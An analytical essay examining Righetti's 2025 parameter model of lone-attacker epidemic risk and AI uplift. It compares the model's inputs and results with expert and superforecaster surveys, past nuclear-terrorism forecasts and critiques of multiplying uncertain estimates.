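Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that a lone attacker deliberately causes an epidemic. He works at GovAI, and his definition of a lone attacker includes groups of up to five people who take no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. His model multiplies six parameters:

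- A, the number of people with the relevant education and enough money to try.
- L, the share of them who could do the laboratory work under good conditions.
- O, the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside a laboratory, including the police.
- R, the share who would actually try in a given year, which he calls the radicalisation rate.
- E, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic.
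- D, the number of deaths if it does.

The first three give the number of people able to carry out an attack. Multiplying that number by R and E gives the yearly chance of an epidemic, and multiplying that chance by D gives expected deaths per year.

Righetti estimates most of these separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The table shows his central estimates for today and, after the arrow, for a scenario with much more helpful AI. The rows without a letter are products of the others.

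| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| O: would get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Able people | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| R: would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attempts by able people, per 1,000 years | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.3 → 10.4 |

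The entries in the column for today add up to about 97,500 able people and 7.7 attempts per 1,000 years. Righetti puts E at 20%, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, or one in roughly 650 years. In the AI scenario, the totals are 1.1 million able people and 56 attempts per 1,000 years, which gives a chance of about 1.1% a year. Righetti's own totals differ slightly because they come from simulations that draw each input at random from its range. In those simulations, the number of able people rises from 89,000 to 981,000 and the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.05%.

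A summary table in his study labels O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but he uses it in the text and arithmetic as the share who succeed. The second meaning must be right, because the first would give more than 200,000 able people today instead of 89,000.

The number of able people rises about elevenfold in the AI scenario, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that rarely try. Today PhDs are a fifth of the able people but account for three quarters of the expected attempts, because Righetti assumes that they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates and thirty times as likely as everyone else. AI only doubles the number of able PhDs, but it multiplies the number of able science graduates by 11 and the number of able people in the last group by 20.

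Righetti also doubles R for everyone without a PhD, reasoning that more people will try if they know AI has improved their chances. This assumption narrows the gap. If R stayed the same, the risk in the AI scenario would be about 0.7%, between four and five times the starting figure. The doubling is a judgement, and no data on attackers support or contradict it.

The 1% is also conditional on a randomised trial finding that AI gets ten more science graduates in every hundred through a demanding laboratory procedure in three months, on judges rating the AI-assisted plans as satisfactory, and on nobody adding new safeguards. The Active Site trial, which tested AI models from 2025 on easier tasks, found no such gain. Newer models may do better, but no published trial has yet produced the result in the scenario.

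Righetti puts D at 2.5 million deaths, based on the size of natural epidemics. Multiplied by 0.15%, that gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year. He reports 2,000, apparently because he uses the median of his simulations, which is lower than the mean when a few results are enormous. He reports 14,000 for the AI scenario. In a further scenario, where AI also helps attackers cause worse epidemics, the yearly risk rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000.

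### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the best-supported input. Righetti took American figures on degrees awarded each year, multiplied them by the number of working-age year groups, and adjusted for wealth and for the rest of the world. Even so, the estimates for biology PhDs range from 40,000 to 400,000.

For L, he found only one published estimate, in which 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled people 55–75%. In a larger survey, the estimates were about 1% for science graduates and 11% for PhDs. As a rough check, he used error rates in other technical work to estimate L for science graduates and got about 0.02%, a fiftieth of the survey figure. His 1% therefore rests mostly on expert opinion, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly.

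L depends heavily on persistence, because people who keep trying are more likely to succeed. Righetti compared terrorist case histories with a survey and, as a check, with how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. He concluded that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend one month, about 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. According to the survey medians, people who keep going for at least a year account for 63% of the success he expects from science graduates. AI that only speeds up the most determined people would therefore add less than AI that helps people who would otherwise quit finish within a few months.

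O comes partly from past attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Righetti reports that a University of Maryland database lists 581 attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors.

| Attempts | Number | Weapon acquired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CBRN | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Biological agents, by individuals | 48 | 10 | 21% |

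These figures measure whether people acquired a weapon, not how many used it or harmed anyone. They also combine laboratory failures with arrests and other practical failures, although the model counts laboratory success separately in L. Righetti thinks the database overstates success, because an acquired weapon attracts more notice than an abandoned attempt. But some of the materials in it are more closely watched than the equipment in his scenario.

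His other comparisons for O are much less similar to the event he wants to forecast. Two of 32 plots to assassinate American presidents since the Second World War (6%) injured or killed the target, and 18 of 23 sophisticated robberies (78%) succeeded. He treats these rates as lower and upper limits, which leaves a wide range to choose from when there is no direct reference class.

The attempt rate, R, is the weakest input. The CBRN database lists 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had science degrees. In a second collection of cases, about two science graduates might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to. Righetti divides those two by roughly 200 million person-years, where one person-year is one person observed for one year, and gets 0.01 attempts per million person-years. Because the count is so small, the true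 rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.036 per million, a thirtyfold range, even if nobody missed or misjudged a case.

Righetti also compared the rate with that of presidential assassination plots, about 0.1 per million person-years, and settled on 0.03 for science graduates. Applied to everybody in the model, including people who would fail, his rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or about 85 over the 32 years in which the database lists 13 people. Either most attempts stay hidden, as he suspects, or the rates are too high.

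Most of the 85 come from the 200 million people without science degrees. Overestimating their rate would make little difference to the estimate of today's risk, since they account for only 3% of the expected attempts by able people. In the AI scenario their share is 18%, so the same error would matter more as AI improved.

### What other forecasters expect

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1% today and 0.6% in the AI scenario, close to Righetti's. They had read his draft and estimates before making their own, so their agreement supports his figures less than independent estimates would. They also disagreed with each other so much that some of their ranges didn't overlap. The six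 experts expected AI to raise the number of able people to 350,000, about a third of his figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a larger survey from 2025 whose participants hadn't seen his estimates. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

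Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute then found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. If the experts meant their conditional forecast literally, they should have put the risk at about 1.5% by then.

A later survey suggests that forecasters as a group didn't raise their estimates once the condition was met. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute questioned 77 forecasters about the Active Site trial and about the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate for the outbreak was 0.3%, the same as the experts' starting figure in the earlier survey. It fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned that AI hadn't helped novices finish the core tasks. The two surveys didn't question the same people, so no individual necessarily changed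 their mind. Still, the absence of the predicted fivefold increase is a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts.

Forecasters also expected a smaller effect from laboratory skill than from test scores. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that, in a repeat of the trial, 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in success rates slightly more than doubled the expected risk. Most respondents thought such a result was a long way off. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

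| Forecast | Event | Yearly risk at the start | Yearly risk if the AI condition is met | AI condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attackers cause an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% | Trial shows a ten-point gain for science graduates, and AI also helps with planning |
| His reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Humans cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% | AI matches a top team of virologists on a test |
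| Parry and colleagues | Humans cause an outbreak with over 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.7% | Trial finds that novices succeed five times as often with AI |

The rows don't measure the same thing. Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and governments and organised groups could cause some of the outbreaks in the last two rows. A conditional forecast can also mix the effect of AI with other expectations. Someone told to assume that AI has passed a difficult test may conclude that AI is improving quickly in general and raise their estimate of the risk for that reason too.

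The surveys also asked about safeguards. Experts in the 2025 survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts do the laboratory work, but at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safety restrictions harder to get around and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. They expected the two measures to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. In Righetti's model, stronger safeguards that halved O for everyone without a PhD would also lower the risk, from his estimate of 1.05% to about 0.7%.

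### What a record of no attacks can show

Nobody is known to have deliberately caused an epidemic of the kind Righetti describes. That record is some evidence about the risk, but not enough to conclude that the risk is tiny.

If an event has a fixed yearly probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10% a year, the chance of fifty years without an event is about one in 200, so the record rules out very high estimates. At 1.05% the chance is 59%, and at 0.15% it is 93%. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should favour the lower one after fifty years without an event, but only by about 61 to 39.

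Future data will be just as slow to show whether AI has raised the risk. If AI raised the annual risk to 1.05% tomorrow, there would still be a 90% chance of no such epidemic in the next ten years. Past years without one also come from a time when fewer people had the necessary skills. If AI changes how many people can attack, those years belong to a different reference class.

Even a record of no attacks can help test a forecast, as estimates of nuclear terrorism show. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a US congressional hearing that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though it could be 10%. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected that 20% a year comes to nearly 90% over ten years, and its author put the risk about ten times lower. Nineteen years have passed without such an attack. The chance of that would be about 1% if the risk were 20% every year,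 and 68% if it were 2%. The record counts heavily against 20%, but can't distinguish 2% from 0.2%.

The main argument for breaking an attack into steps is that some of the steps have data, even though the whole sequence has never happened. People have tried to obtain CBRN weapons hundreds of times, and trials can measure laboratory skill. But the data are thinnest for the attempt rate, and every other estimate in the forecast is multiplied by it.

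### The 2005 survey that expected too much

Forecasters have tried to fill this gap with expert opinion before. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains the answers of 85 specialists in security and weapons control. Richard Lugar, then a US senator, had sent the questions to 132 people.

| Attack somewhere in the world within ten years | Average answer | Median answer |
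|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 30.5% | 15% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 39.8% | 40% |

A dirty bomb is an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Lugar put the risk of at least one of these attacks at up to 70% over ten years, but warned that the four risks weren't independent. By 2015 there had been no nuclear attack, no major biological attack and no dirty bomb on that scale. Fighters in Iraq and Syria had used chemical weapons, so the chemical forecast is harder to score.

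None of the three events happened within ten years. Even if the experts' average answers were right and the three risks were independent, there was a 29% chance of that outcome. With the median answers, the chance was 38%. But none of the events happened in the next decade either. If the same rates had continued, the chance of twenty years without any of them would have been only 8% to 15%. The experts probably set the risk too high, though one survey can't show by how much.

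Michael Krepon, one of the 85, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to hold up. To explain the pessimism, he quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who said that the people interested in the question are those inclined to worry about it. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, collected other reactions to the survey, including a Wall Street Journal column in which Carl Bialik argued that experts gain prominence and perhaps funding when people believe the risk is high.

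The same bias could affect surveys about AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts from an earlier tournament into yearly rates. Specialists put the risk of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.18% a year up to 2030, and superforecasters put it at 0.04%. Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters about the Active Site trial, in which 5.2% of novices finished the core tasks with AI. The virologists' median forecast was 40%, and the superforecasters' was 16%.

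Forecasters have overestimated novices and underestimated AI models, for example by expecting AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. Correcting only one of these errors would bias the forecast, and nobody knows which matters more for the risk.

The 15 people who predicted the trial best put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, and lowered their estimate to 0.10% after seeing the results. This is some reason to prefer the lower figures, but skill at predicting an eight-week trial may not carry over to predicting an event that happens less than once a century.

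### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the chances of separate steps is accurate only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks also multiply this way, but steps are often not independent, and the error can be large. In an invented example, 10 of 100 would-be attackers are highly capable and have an 80% chance at each of two steps, while the other 90 have a 2% chance at each. Across the whole group, 9.8% succeed at each step, and multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 1%. The real rate is 6.4%, because the same capable people tend to pass both steps.

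Several reviewers raised this problem with an earlier draft of Righetti's work. Someone who has managed the laboratory work is probably better organised than the average terrorist, so Righetti raised O above the roughly 20% that his comparisons suggested for novices. He made this adjustment by judgement and didn't model the correlation formally.

AI complicates the adjustment. If it gets less capable people through the laboratory work, those who pass will no longer be unusually capable, and a larger share of them should fail at the practical obstacles. But AI might also help them with those obstacles. Righetti assumes that the two effects roughly cancel, so he leaves O unchanged in his AI scenario. If AI helped mainly with laboratory work, his 1.05% would be too high.

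People who know they could succeed may also be more willing to try, which is one reason Righetti gives PhDs a higher attempt rate. In his model, if AI raised only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If it raised only their attempt rate, from 0.03 to 1 per million, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. If it raised both, they would exceed 100,000. A forecast that changes one factor at a time would miss most of the combined effect.

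### Are the numbers too precise to trust?

Critics object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available research and found it early-stage, often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency. Better studies have appeared since, but most concern knowledge and laboratory skill, and the attempt rate remains as uncertain as before.

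Righetti's inputs illustrate the critics' point. He multiplies three rough judgements (40%, 50% and 80%) to get 16% for E, and then uses about 20%. He writes that he raised O to 50% for novices capable of the laboratory work, but his tables list 26% or 33%. Using 50% would barely change today's risk, at about 0.19%, but would raise the AI scenario to about 2%, nearly double his headline figure of 1.05%. He gives that figure a range of 0.15% to 13%, so these discrepancies fall well within his stated uncertainty.

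People also drop caveats when they repeat numbers. Baxter and colleagues cite a news headline that reported Lugar's combined 70% for four kinds of attack as a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism, and a blog post that misread his probabilities as a 30 to 40% increase in the likelihood of an attack.

Righetti replies that decisions about AI have to be made anyway, and that a simple model lets others see and dispute its assumptions. An online version lets anyone enter different values. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, similarly suggests that studying the risk of nuclear war could help policymakers even if it never produces a precise figure. A 2005 University of Washington paper responding to Lugar's survey argues that a little information, however flawed, is better than none.

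That last argument is too generous, because a bad number can mislead people who would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. Edieal Pinker, who discussed Lugar's survey in a 2005 paper on terror warnings, gave a better rule, to look for conclusions that don't depend much on any particular value. Some of Righetti's conclusions pass this test. E is the same in both of his main scenarios, so an error in it wouldn't change the sevenfold increase. His finding that most newly able people would come from outside the small group of specialists also holds across a wide range of inputs, because there are so many more non-specialists.

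The size of the increase is less certain, but the estimates all fall between about twofold and sevenfold. Righetti estimates a sevenfold rise in risk, his reviewers a sixfold rise, and the six experts among those reviewers a threefold rise. The 2025 survey gives a fivefold rise, and Parry and colleagues' forecasters slightly more than a doubling, each for a different level of AI ability. The starting risk is far less certain, with Righetti's range running from 0.02% to 1.4% a year. Doubling the lowest figure gives one epidemic every 2,500 years, and multiplying the highest by seven gives one about every ten years.
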